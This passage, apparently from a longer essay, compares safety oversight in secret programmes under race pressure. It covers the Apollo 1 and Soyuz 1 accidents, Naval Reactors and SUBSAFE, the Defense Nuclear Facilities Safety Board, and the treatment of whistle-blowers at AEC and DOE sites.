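NASA had warnings about North American Aviation, the company that built the Apollo cabin. In late 1965 Major General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, led a review of the company because its work was over budget and late, with the first spacecraft meant to carry a crew more than a year behind schedule. In the letter and notes now known as the *Phillips Report* (Phillips, 1965), he told the company's president that he had no substantive reason for confidence in its future performance. The reviewers found poor workmanship, defects that the company's inspectors missed and NASA's caught, and hardware that left the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do. James Webb, who headed NASA, apparently did not know about the report until after the fire. Similarly, the head of the AEC did not know about many reactor incidents at Savannah River.

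On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad, 25 days before their planned flight. To check the cabin for leaks, the test team filled it with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. The cabin then held more than five times as much oxygen as it would have with ordinary air, and no nitrogen to slow a fire. In space, the oxygen pressure would have been only 5 pounds per square inch. *The Apollo 1 Fire* (Campbell, 2017), a medical history, reports that NASA had over-pressurised the same cabin with pure oxygen in two earlier tests without a fire.

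An electrical fault probably started the fire. The inner hatch opened inwards, and the pressure inside held it shut. Even in ideal conditions it took 40 to 70 seconds to open, according to Air & Space's *Apollo's Worst Day*. The three men soon lost consciousness from toxic gases and died. Campbell notes that the hatch had no explosive release because one had failed on Grissom's capsule during an earlier programme, so the response to that failure made the fire deadlier.

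The official inquiry, the Apollo 204 Review Board, reported in April. Its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and criticised everyone responsible for the test for failing to recognise this. No fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by. *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site, explains that the usual precautions applied only to tests that NASA had classed as hazardous. The board also found signs of hurry. The company had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and the test team received 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before the test. The board concluded that the late revisions to the procedures had not contributed to the fire.

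Most of the board's members worked for NASA, and according to *Chariots for Apollo*, another history of the programme, many reporters doubted that the full story would come out. Britain's inquiry into the Windscale fire had also been internal, but NASA published its board's findings, and both houses of Congress then held wider hearings. NASA officials told senators that the problems in the Phillips review were unrelated to the accident. This was partly true, because Phillips had looked at schedules, costs and quality rather than cabin gas. But the board named faulty wiring and poor workmanship among the hazards, and Phillips had complained about workmanship 13 months before the fire. In *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences praised the review but said nobody had clearly explained why NASA let matters get so bad before acting.

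NASA redesigned the hatch, restricted flammable materials in the cabin and used a mixture of gases while the spacecraft stood on the launch pad. It kept low-pressure pure oxygen for the flight because the spacecraft's light structure depended on it. Crewed Apollo flights started 20 months later than they otherwise might have. NASA used the delay to catch up on the lunar lander and the Moon rocket, which were also behind schedule. Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!* reports that Deke Slayton, the astronauts' chief, thought the programme might never have reached the Moon if the fire had not exposed its problems. NASA still landed on the Moon first, in July 1969.

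Openness had not prevented the Apollo 1 fire, and some of the failures resembled those at Baikonur. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) suggests that Soviet safety management failed because of cultural and political values. That may be true of Nedelin's behaviour, but NASA also allowed people into a dangerous situation without proper emergency plans. Both inquiries found that managers had trusted a hazardous procedure too much.

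### Would news of Bondarenko's death have saved the Apollo crew?

Oberg argued that knowing an oxygen fire had killed a cosmonaut might have been enough to prevent the Apollo 1 fire. The two accidents were similar in that the people inside could not get out quickly, materials burned fiercely in the extra oxygen, and there was no effective way to put the fire out.

But American engineers already knew about such fires. In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, Charles counts at least seven earlier fires in American test facilities. Three happened during uncrewed tests of Apollo life-support equipment. Another killed two Navy divers in 1965 in a high-pressure chamber used for deep-diving research. Medical journals had discussed the danger too. Navy researchers recommended keeping oxygen below 40 percent. But a 1963 paper on spacecraft atmospheres argued that any breathable gas would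 support a fire and that adding a second gas would make no significant practical difference.

Campbell found no published study of pure oxygen above normal air pressure, the condition that made the Apollo test so dangerous. News of Bondarenko's death would not have provided that information, because his chamber held only about 50 to 60 percent oxygen, at reduced pressure. American secrecy may have mattered more than Soviet secrecy, since the report on one American test fire, in pure oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, was classified and staff without clearance could not read it.

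Even a well-known accident did not always change behaviour. Four days after the Apollo fire, two Air Force technicians died in a pure-oxygen chamber. Charles also points out that NASA was slow to learn from Soviet accidents it did know about. After three cosmonauts died in 1971 when their cabin lost pressure, Soviet crews began wearing pressure suits for launch and landing, but shuttle astronauts did not get similar protection until after 1986. Nobody can rule out Oberg's claim, because a cosmonaut's death might have impressed someone at NASA more than another laboratory fire. News of it would probably still not have prevented Apollo 1.

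Oberg has a stronger case on spacewalks, where Soviet secrecy hid something the Americans did not already know. In 1965 a cosmonaut nearly died because he struggled to move outside his spacecraft, but Soviet officials described the walk as easy. NASA underestimated the difficulty, and the next year an American astronaut got into serious trouble with the same problem.

### Soyuz 1

In March 1967 General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviet programme was not rushing. Vladimir Komarov died on the first crewed Soyuz flight less than seven weeks later.

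Soviet leaders wanted a flight soon. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, during which NASA had flown ten crewed missions, and both May Day and the revolution's fiftieth anniversary were approaching. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on recordings of the flight and participants' diaries, describes three failed test flights before Komarov's. The first spacecraft was destroyed on its way back to Earth. The second was still on the ground when its rocket exploded and wrecked the launch pad. Searchers recovered the third from the bottom of a lake with a hole burned in its heat shield. In April engineers reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft that were due to dock with each other. Kamanin had told officials in March that he had full confidence in the flight, but in a diary entry from 15 April, quoted in The Space Review, he admitted that he did not.

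Most of the designers had recommended going ahead, so the decision was not simply an order from above. A majority overruled at least three senior people who objected, none of whom had foreseen a parachute failure. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, complained in 1990 of constant pressure from officials but denied that it had led his deputies to make mistakes.

Soyuz 1 reached orbit, but one of its two solar panels failed to open and it had trouble orienting itself. Controllers cancelled the second launch and brought Komarov back early. During the descent, a small parachute could not pull the main one out of its container. The reserve then tangled with the small parachute, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

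The inquiry concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the container and jammed the main parachute. The test flights had not revealed the problem because two never got as far as opening a parachute normally, and in the third the hole in the heat shield let the pressure equalise. At least four drop tests also missed it. Another uncrewed flight with an intact capsule would have been the first full test of the parachute in real conditions, and it might well have failed with nobody on board. This makes Soyuz 1 the clearest case of harm from race pressure among the four. The second spacecraft had the same defect, so the three cosmonauts waiting to fly on it would almost certainly have died too if they had launched.

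Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party official who oversaw the space programme and had pressed for the flight, led the inquiry. Even so, the inquiry led to real improvements. Engineers made the parachute container larger and conical, polished its inside walls and added a separate system for releasing the small parachute. They also began photographing each parachute as it was packed. No cosmonaut has since died because a Soyuz parachute failed.

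The inquiry was less reliable on who was to blame. The Space Review reports that engineers privately shared another explanation, in which factory workers had heated the capsules to harden their protective coating without covering the parachute containers. Resin would have left the inside walls rough and sticky. Some factory workers denied this, and it remains unproven. Fear for people's jobs helped keep this explanation out of the official account, and the head of the parachute institute lost his post. The polished walls and larger container would have helped under either explanation, so the engineers may have fixed the right fault without publicly agreeing on its cause.

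The Soviet press announced Komarov's death promptly and blamed twisted parachute lines, but Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* notes that the exact circumstances stayed largely secret for decades. In the absence of details, rumours spread that he had screamed or wept on the way down, but the recordings show that he remained calm through a day of failures.

### NASA's safety panel and Challenger

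Congress made one institutional change after the Apollo fire, creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in August 1967 through *Public Law 90-67* (U.S. Congress, 1967). The panel reviews NASA's safety studies and plans and now advises both the agency's head and Congress. It brought outside experts into a programme that had largely judged its own safety, but it lacks some of what outside oversight requires. NASA's head appoints its members, up to a maximum of nine, according to the later text of the law in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2477*. The panel can warn NASA about a hazard but cannot order work to stop.

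Independent members were also hard to find. General Carroll Dunn, an army engineer, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Carroll H. Dunn* that Webb struggled to find people with experience of large projects who worked for neither NASA nor its contractors. Britain's prime minister had faced a similar shortage after the Windscale fire.

By 1986 NASA had lost much of the caution that followed the fire. Apollo crews had worn pressure suits at launch and had a rocket that could pull their cabin clear of a failing booster, but shuttle crews had neither. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission traced the accident to a failed seal in a booster rocket, but also blamed schedule pressure and a weak safety organisation. The race to the Moon had been over for 17 years, so NASA had become less cautious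 without a rival close behind, even though the safety panel had existed throughout.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* reported that all nine members of NASA's safety panel resigned after the accident report and members of Congress criticised it. Congress kept the panel, and NASA scheduled a panel meeting for August 2026.

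## Naval Reactors and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: two ways to oversee secret work

Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, had much in common with the weapons plants. Its work was secret, the Navy wanted ships quickly because of the Soviet threat, and the office set and enforced its own safety standards. Yet it reports no reactor accident since it began in 1948. Its ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power by April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). The wider programme, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), reports over 7,600 reactor-years, the combined running time of all its reactors.

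Congress took a different approach to the weapons plants in 1988, creating an outside board that can examine secret work and criticise it in public but cannot order it to stop.

### How Rickover organised the programme

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer who became an admiral, founded Naval Reactors and directed it for 34 years. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so he answered to both the customer for the reactors and the agency that developed them. His office was responsible for each reactor from design through construction, crew training and repair to disposal, so engineers who accepted a weak design could expect to deal with the consequences themselves.

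NASA sent a team to learn from Naval Reactors and published the results five months after the loss of the shuttle Columbia (NASA, 2003). Naval Reactors had about 380 staff at its headquarters, including 300 engineers, and another 240 people at laboratories, shipyards and contractors' plants. The director personally interviewed every officer who applied to run a reactor and made the final decision on each application. Even the head of public communications had technical training in nuclear engineering or a related field.

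The director of Naval Reactors learned of problems in several ways. The heads of field offices and the main contractors wrote to him and spoke with him privately at least every two weeks. Captains of nuclear ships wrote every three months, or monthly during repairs. Crews had to report any departure from normal operation, and the director received a copy of each report. Most described trivial faults such as blown fuses and loose wires, which managers wanted to hear about because they believed that correcting small faults prevented large ones. At Savannah River, by contrast, reports of melted fuel seem to have gone no further than the local federal office.

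Naval Reactors also put its decisions in writing. The headquarters engineer responsible for answering a proposed change wrote a finished reply and sent it to the other technical sections concerned for agreement. A pink copy went to the director, who could put the reply on hold. If the engineers could not agree, those who objected wrote a dissent and the director decided. The safety section had an equal voice but no veto. Naval Reactors therefore had no stop authority independent of the director, who was also responsible for delivering the reactors. It did remove one source of pressure by paying its main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses.

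In February 1982, as Rickover's tenure ended, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve this structure. The order requires one technically qualified director for the programme's units in both departments (Reagan Library, 1982). The director serves for eight years and has direct access to both secretaries, neither of whom can end the term early without the other's agreement. Congress made the order law in 1984 and restated it in December 2025. The order stays in force "until changed by law," under the current wording given in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

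The programme also sought some outside review by sending safety analyses of new designs to the NRC, although the law did not require this. GAO (1991) describes a case in which the NRC objected that a training reactor might release too much radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered modifications. The NRC's role was advisory, so it could not have forced the change.

### The loss of the Thresher

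On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress, gives the Navy's usual explanation. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Spray shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost its main propulsion. The crew tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice blocked the pipes.

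The shipyard had known that some joints were weak. About 3,000 of the submarine's pipe joints were silver-brazed, or joined with a silver solder. During the last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of the older joints with ultrasound and found 14 percent substandard. The yard did not test the rest. An admiral later told Congress that the yard's commander had not considered the joints dangerous and was trying to meet a deadline.

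Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* reports that the yard's workers built the nuclear plant to exacting tolerances but treated specifications elsewhere on the ship as goals, although the written requirements were fairly similar. After a brazed joint failed aboard the Thresher in 1961, Rickover required welded joints in the reactor's seawater systems and in all pipes passing through the reactor compartment, but the rest of the ship kept its brazed joints.

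This comparison is useful because the nuclear plant and the rest of the submarine had the same builder, faced the same rival and were built under the same secrecy. Only the nuclear plant had an owner with the authority and expertise to insist on the specifications.

However, Rickover's office bore some of the blame. A volunteer team that sued for the inquiry's records and analysed them for the U.S. Naval Institute notes that Rickover had agreed in 1961 to run the reactor's cooling pumps at high speed during deep dives, to allow quick acceleration. At high speed the pumps needed more electricity than the battery could supply, so a power failure would stop them and shut down the reactor. The shutdown procedure then cut off steam to the engines. Rickover testified that the hot reactor would still have held enough heat to drive the submarine to the surface. His office had developed a procedure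 for using that heat, but had not approved it for general use.

A second article for the U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the brazed joints leaked rather than causing major flooding. If so, the loss of propulsion mattered even more. The programme's record therefore covers less than it seems to. The Thresher's reactor apparently shut down as designed, so the sinking does not count as a reactor accident, even though the shutdown probably contributed to it.

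The Navy kept most of the testimony secret for more than fifty years. When it released papers after the lawsuit, it still blacked out some technical details, including the depth of the test dive, according to CBS News.

### SUBSAFE

The Navy created a certification programme called SUBSAFE within two months of the sinking. Its only purposes are to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. The Navy defines a boundary around everything essential to those two tasks and certifies the design, material, manufacture and testing of everything inside it.

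The Navy will not certify a part, however well made, without written evidence such as weld records and test results signed by the people who did the work. Anyone who later opens a certified system must record the work and show that the system again meets the standard. Auditors check individual submarines before they go to sea and inspect the shipyards and offices responsible for them.

Sullivan describes three separate headquarters offices. The programme manager handles cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and approves exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. The manager collects the evidence for certification, but the other two offices must approve it before a senior official lets the submarine sail. All three belong to the same naval command, so the oversight is internal, but the person responsible for the deadline does not also decide whether a faulty joint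 is acceptable.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, about one every three years. In the following forty years it lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved much older designs. Even so, better designs alone don't easily explain the fall from 16 losses to one, since the Thresher, lost in 1963, was the most advanced attack submarine of its day.

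In the mid-1980s, a new safety office and a group of senior experts reviewed the programme and found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success." Some people were again treating standards as goals, as others had on the Thresher. The audits exposed this before the Navy lost another submarine, whereas Rocky Flats and NASA each had a second disaster.

### Other explanations for the reactor record

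Much of the evidence for Naval Reactors' safety comes from the programme itself. For example, three of its staff prepared the report that gives its yearly radiation figures, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026), and its director approved it.

The GAO's 1991 review is the best outside check on Naval Reactors. Congress requested it after allegations of unsafe conditions at Knolls, one of the programme's two laboratories. Investigators invited more than 4,000 people who worked there to come forward, took some measurements themselves and read over 1,700 incident reports. They found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel, and no sign in records back to 1967 that anyone had exceeded the federal radiation exposure limit of 5 rem (0.05 sieverts) a year. They also found some wrongly classified documents, but no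 pattern of using classification to hide problems.

The review covered laboratories and reactors on land but not ships at sea, where the record depends more heavily on the Navy's own account. By 2003 the programme had trained more than 107,000 sailors to run reactors, so it would have struggled to hide a major accident, though a smaller one would have been easier to hide. Even when many workers know about an incident, the public may not. Savannah River's workers knew about incidents that the public did not hear of for decades.

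Naval Reactors also had an easier technical job than the weapons plants. Most of its reactors are pressurised-water reactors, a design that engineers refined over decades. They are small, and the seven training reactors operating in 1991 had less combined power than one typical commercial reactor. A submarine has no tanks of separation waste like Mayak's and no plutonium workshop like those at Rocky Flats. But the choice of reactor cannot fully explain Naval Reactors' safety record, because the Soviet navy also relied mainly on pressurised-water reactors and had several serious accidents with them, including one aboard the submarine K-19 in 1961.

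Money and staff probably helped too. In 2003 the two laboratories employed about 5,500 people and worked only for the programme. Including headquarters and field offices, the programme had roughly 60 people for each of its 103 reactors, not counting crews and shipyard workers. Savannah River, by comparison, put off training and repairs for years.

Finally, the Navy had strong reasons of its own to care about reactor safety. Crews live beside the reactor for months at a time, and nuclear ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies. A serious accident could close many of those ports to them. Mayak's managers faced no comparable penalty for contaminating villages whose residents could not complain.

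None of these explanations accounts for the contrast inside the Thresher, where the Navy's money and incentives were the same for both parts of the ship. Rickover's organisation therefore deserves some of the credit. But it depends heavily on the quality of one powerful director, whose judgement can do harm elsewhere. The Navy's chief of personnel told the Thresher inquiry that Rickover had rejected well-qualified submarine commanders, which left the nuclear fleet short of experienced officers. The Thresher's last captain and his deputy had never served on a deep-diving submarine of its kind.

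### A board with access but no authority

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988, as concern grew over Savannah River and the other weapons plants. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a DOE presentation (Sosson, 2026), quotes the Board's legal mission, which is to advise the energy secretary "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator" of the plants. Congress thus let DOE keep regulating its own plants, with the Board as an independent critic.

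The law gives the Board five seats for civilian experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints the members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the DNFSB. This makes the Board more independent than NASA's safety panel, because NASA's head appoints that panel's members. The Board's members and staff have security clearances, and it stations inspectors at the main weapons sites. It can hold hearings and require DOE to report on a problem.

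The Board acts mainly by publishing formal recommendations. The energy secretary may reject a recommendation but must respond publicly, according to the Exchange Monitor. The Board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or halt work, and Naval Reactors is exempt from its review.

### One recommendation, from 2003 to 2014

The Board's Recommendation 2004-1 shows how this works. The Department of Energy (DOE) was planning to give its field offices and contractors more responsibility for nuclear safety. According to a DOE transcript, the Board held a hearing on the department's oversight in September 2003 and invited Navy officials to explain how their command supervised dangerous work. The Board's chairman, John Conway, had observed the Thresher inquiry forty years earlier as a congressional staff member.

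On 21 May 2004 the DNFSB (2004) unanimously approved a recommendation on the oversight of complex, high-hazard nuclear operations. It asked the Department of Energy (DOE) to make sure that competent federal staff could check the work before delegating more authority. It also wanted a central technical authority responsible for safety standards, much as the Navy had for submarines. DOE accepted the recommendation two months later, promising in its reply that it would "not sacrifice safety to meet production goals."

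DOE and the Board took another year to agree on the details. DOE sent a plan in December 2004 and a more detailed version in June 2005, which the DNFSB (2005) accepted with conditions that August. The plan created senior officials called Central Technical Authorities and an office for nuclear safety research. The Board expected it to improve oversight significantly and make an accident less likely.

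The Board closed the recommendation on 1 May 2014, almost ten years after issuing it. According to a Department of Energy (DOE) document list, the Board used its closing letter to give DOE six months to report on its ability to oversee safety and its criteria for judging whether that oversight was effective. The Board had obtained real changes in DOE's organisation, but after a decade it still could not assume that DOE knew how well they worked. A regulator with licensing power could have made the new arrangements a condition of continued operation.

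### Restricted access and missing members

In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which restricted the Board's access. The order allowed DOE to withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and it excluded lower-hazard facilities from the Board's oversight. It also defined public safety as the safety of people outside a site's boundary, although the Board had long also examined risks to workers.

Congress sided with the Board. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 gave it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it needed, and confirmed that its remit included workers' safety. DOE revised its order in 2020. The Board could not have overturned DOE's restrictions alone, so its access depended on Congress being willing to defend it.

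The same act made it harder to keep the Board staffed because it stopped members, in most cases, from serving past the end of their terms, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The Board needs three members for a quorum, which it lost in October 2023, regained when Patricia Lee arrived in September 2024, and lost again early in 2025 when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) notes that the Board had not had all five members since before the Covid pandemic. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the acting chairman's term ended in October 2025, leaving Lee as the only member.

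Some work could continue without a quorum. The departing chairman, Thomas Summers, authorised senior staff to keep demanding reports from DOE, and engineers still visited the plants. That month the Board sent DOE a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). But The Spokesman-Review reported that in January 2026, after a full year without a quorum, the Board would be able to offer only "nonbinding advice." Its formal recommendations do not bind DOE either, but the energy secretary has to answer them publicly. A president can therefore take away much of the Board's influence by leaving seats empty, and the quorum has lapsed under presidents of both parties.

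### New rules for test reactors

DOE now also regulates some commercial reactors. The NRC normally oversees these through a public process, but a 2025 executive order made DOE responsible for a group of test reactors. The order instructs DOE to approve at least three, with the aim of starting a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026 (Michigan Public, 2025). That date is Independence Day, not a technical milestone. About ten start-ups joined the programme, with billions of dollars in private capital, much of it from Silicon Valley. Supporters hope the reactors will lead to new sources of electricity for AI data centres.

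During the autumn and winter of 2025, DOE officials rewrote the safety rules for these reactors and showed them to the companies but not to the public (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*). The changes reduced security requirements and weakened protection for groundwater. At a meeting with the companies in June 2025, a DOE lawyer had described the speed the department expected of them and added, "our job is to meet you." DOE published the rules in February 2026, about a month after NPR (2026) revealed that they existed.

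The new rules apply to the test reactors, not to the weapons plants. Looser rules do not prove that a reactor is unsafe, and some of the old requirements may have been unnecessary for small experimental designs. But outsiders could not judge that while the rules were secret, and the agency that wrote them was also trying to meet the deadline. For these reactors, the executive order recombined promotion and regulation, which Congress had separated when it created the NRC.

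## Insiders who objected in the American and Soviet programmes

Outside overseers of secret work often learn from employees where to look. The 1988 hearing on Savannah River, for example, drew on an internal memorandum leaked to a Senate investigator. Several of the best-known objectors told their managers first and went to newspapers, legislators or the police only when that failed, and most of them suffered for it.

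### Gofman and Tamplin at Livermore

The AEC could not easily dismiss John Gofman as uninformed. He was a nuclear chemist and a physician, and he had helped discover uranium-233 as a student of Glenn Seaborg, who later chaired the AEC. In 1963 he set up a biomedical division at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, to study fallout and other radiation. In a 1994 interview for the Department of Energy's *Oral Histories*, he recalled that the laboratory's director had offered him a written guarantee that he could return full-time to his professorship at Berkeley.

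Three months into the job, he said, an AEC official called him and five others to Washington to talk Harold Knapp out of publishing a study. Knapp, who worked for the AEC, had calculated that fallout had given some people in Utah about a hundred times the dose of radioactive iodine that the AEC had acknowledged. The six found his work sound and said so, and Knapp published it.

In 1969 Gofman and his colleague Arthur Tamplin challenged the limit on the average dose that nuclear power could give the public, 0.17 rem (0.0017 sieverts) a year. Calabrese sets out their calculation in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*. They assumed that each rem raised the yearly cancer rate by 1 percent. Thirty years at the limit would give a person about 5 rem and so raise the rate by 5 percent, or about 14,000 extra cases a year among Americans over 30. An allowance for children brought the total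 to 16,000, which they later doubled. They wanted the dose limit cut by 90 percent.

Most radiation experts rejected the assumptions behind these figures. Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from much higher doses, and nobody expected the whole country to receive the permitted dose. In 1968 most nuclear power stations released less than 3 percent of the permitted radioactivity into water and less than 1 percent into air, according to an NRC history.

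Senator Edmund Muskie, whose subcommittee dealt with air and water pollution, gave the two men a friendly hearing, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not. Gofman recalled its chairman, Chet Holifield, saying of earlier critics, "We got them, and we'll get you."

The AEC's commissioners decided to let other scientists answer Gofman and Tamplin instead of restricting what the two men published. Managers at Livermore were less tolerant. Roger Batzel, one of the managers, made Tamplin revise a paper, and by July 1970 Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff. The laboratory blamed budget cuts and said seven of the eleven had moved by mutual agreement. Walker, whose history the NRC sponsored, concludes that the staff cut was retaliation. He argues that it hit Tamplin disproportionately hard and that the AEC barely tried to show that his work no longer deserved support. According to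 Gofman, the AEC's inspector general found no evidence of harassment.

Gofman kept his professorship but lost the funding for his chromosome research. By his account, the AEC asked Livermore in 1971 to withdraw the $250,000 a year that paid for it. Livermore refused. The AEC then threatened to cut the same sum from the laboratory's budget, and 13 other people would have lost their jobs. Gofman failed to find the money elsewhere and went back to Berkeley. Two colleagues had told him privately that they agreed with his calculations but were afraid to help because they had no professorship to protect them.

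The dispute with Gofman and Tamplin changed AEC policy. In February 1970, under growing criticism, the commissioners voted to set release goals for power stations at a few percent of the existing limits. They dropped the figures after Holifield said this would undercut his defence of the AEC. In June 1971 they proposed new goals that in effect cut permitted releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public. A National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the risks of radiation recommended assuming, as Gofman and Tamplin had, that risk is proportional to dose even at low doses. About a decade later, official bodies using that assumption estimated the risk at roughly a tenth of the pair's figure. Gofman and Tamplin had probably exaggerated the danger, but they were right that the AEC had room to tighten its limits.

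### Mancuso's study of Hanford workers

In 1964 the AEC hired Thomas Mancuso of the University of Pittsburgh to study whether low doses of radiation harmed workers at its plants. According to *The Health Effects of Low-Dose Radiation on Atomic Workers*, an article that draws on released government files, the AEC funded the study despite doubts about its design because the agency wanted to prove to employees that their exposure was safe.

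In 1974 a researcher in Washington State reported excess cancers among nuclear workers. Thomas Mancuso, who was studying nuclear workers under a government contract, said that officials wanted to refute this report by publishing his preliminary findings, which were reassuring. By his account, he refused because it was too early to publish them, and officials ended his contract in 1977 as a result. The Department of Energy's explanation was that he had produced nothing to publish. GAO's *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979) records both explanations.

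DOE gave the study to other contractors. Mancuso continued on his own, paying for the work partly from his retirement savings, according to Cold War Patriots' *Dr Thomas Mancuso an American Hero*. He, the British epidemiologist Alice Stewart and the statistician George Kneale published a paper linking low doses of radiation to cancer deaths at Hanford. Reviewers who reanalysed the data thought the work was not rigorous enough to support firm conclusions. They found no convincing link but recommended a better-designed study.

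Mancuso's paper may well have been weak, but DOE could still have been wrong to take the study away. When an employer takes control of research into its own workers' health just as the results may become unfavourable, people have little reason to trust its later reassurances. In 1990 DOE agreed to let the Department of Health and Human Services manage studies of its workers' health.

### Ruud and Bricker at Hanford

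Ed Bricker and Casey Ruud both worked for Rockwell at Hanford and reported hazards at Z Plant, a plutonium factory. The government had closed the plant in the mid-1970s and reopened it in 1983 for the Reagan administration's arms build-up.

The Seattle Times' *The Plot To Get Ed Bricker* (1990) reports that Bricker found the plant's drawings left out newer pipes and valves, so a worker who relied on them could send plutonium to the wrong place and start a chain reaction. He also found that the windows of some enclosures were so stained that workers could barely see through them, and that uncertified operators were working in the control room. He complained to his managers, one of whom called him a crybaby. In 1984 he moved at his own request to the waste tanks.

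Ruud, an auditor, found in 1985 and 1986 that Z Plant's managers were not correcting safety violations, and he recommended closing the plant. Rockwell ignored his audits and DOE officials did not read them. In October 1986 The Seattle Times published his findings, and Z Plant closed within days. The Times later wrote that a second plutonium plant had closed, but the Spokesman-Review's *Whistleblower’s Fight Winds Down* reports only a safety investigation there.

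Ruud testified to Congress in October 1987. Early in 1988 Westinghouse, which had replaced Rockwell, laid him off. Congress had just cancelled his project, which could have explained the layoff, but a Labor Department investigator later concluded that Westinghouse had harassed and wrongly dismissed him. Ruud settled for $115,000, but the case continued for years because Westinghouse would not show the settlement to the Labor Department, which by law had to approve it. Taxpayers covered the company's legal costs under an arrangement dating from the Second World War. The Seattle Times' *Whistle-Blower Becomes Watchdog* (1994) reports that DOE eventually hired Ruud to oversee Westinghouse's work on Hanford's waste tanks.

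Rockwell treated Bricker more harshly, although his complaints had achieved less. In March 1986 Bricker left a safety complaint in a telephone message for Mike Lawrence, DOE's manager at Hanford. The rules required Lawrence to keep the complaint confidential, but he called Rockwell's president. That October Rockwell ordered Bricker to see a company psychologist or lose his job.

In January 1987 a workmate told managers that Bricker was in touch with a reporter. Rockwell's general manager ordered a plan for Bricker's "timely termination", and a security official named the operation "Special Item - Mole". Security staff visited people who knew Bricker, and investigators requested his medical records. Officials also asked a worker to pose as a whistle-blower and report back, but he declined. Public relations staff listed possible responses, the last of which was to find out whether Bricker's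 allegations were true.

After Westinghouse took over in 1987, its senior managers ordered an end to the operation, but by March 1989 the company had 11 volumes of material on Bricker. DOE's inspector general was supposed to investigate the harassment. According to a Westinghouse memo, the head of the inspector general's local office told the company that his agents were discounting Bricker's claims, and held his thumbs down as he said it.

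The Labor Department, which had no stake in Hanford's output, reached the opposite conclusion in 1990. It found that Rockwell had violated the rights of Bricker, who still worked at Hanford, and that Westinghouse and DOE had done so to a lesser degree. In 1991 The New York Times reported that DOE's inspector general had found that security staff at the weapons plants illegally used wiretapping and eavesdropping equipment, including against Hanford's safety critics.

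Jim Stone, a Rockwell engineer at Rocky Flats, had a more ambiguous success. He warned in 1982 that the company's plan to mix sludge from waste ponds with cement would fail. Rockwell laid him off in 1986, and the following year he took his allegations to the FBI, which raided the plant in 1989. The cement blocks did crumble, but not for the reason he had predicted. A jury found against Rockwell, but in 2007 the Supreme Court denied Stone a share of the damages because he had no direct knowledge of the fault behind the verdict.

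### Losing a clearance

Employers and officials could also end a career without dismissing anyone. People who worked on weapons needed a security clearance to enter the buildings, read the documents and discuss the work with colleagues. If officials suspended an engineer's clearance, he could stay on the payroll with nothing to do, and his employer could later say truthfully that it had no suitable work for him. Other weapons contractors also required a clearance, and an engineer who looked for civilian work might have few publications to show for years of secret research.

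A clearance decision was also harder to challenge than a dismissal. The Labor Department could test an employer's reasons for laying someone off, as it did with Ruud. But in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not judge whether officials had been right to deny a clearance.

The most famous objector was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the AEC revoked his clearance a day before it was due to expire. He kept his job at a private institute but lost his influence on weapons policy. The AEC's motive may have been retaliation, but it may also have been that he had associated with Communists and lied to security officers. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because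 the AEC had not followed its own rules.

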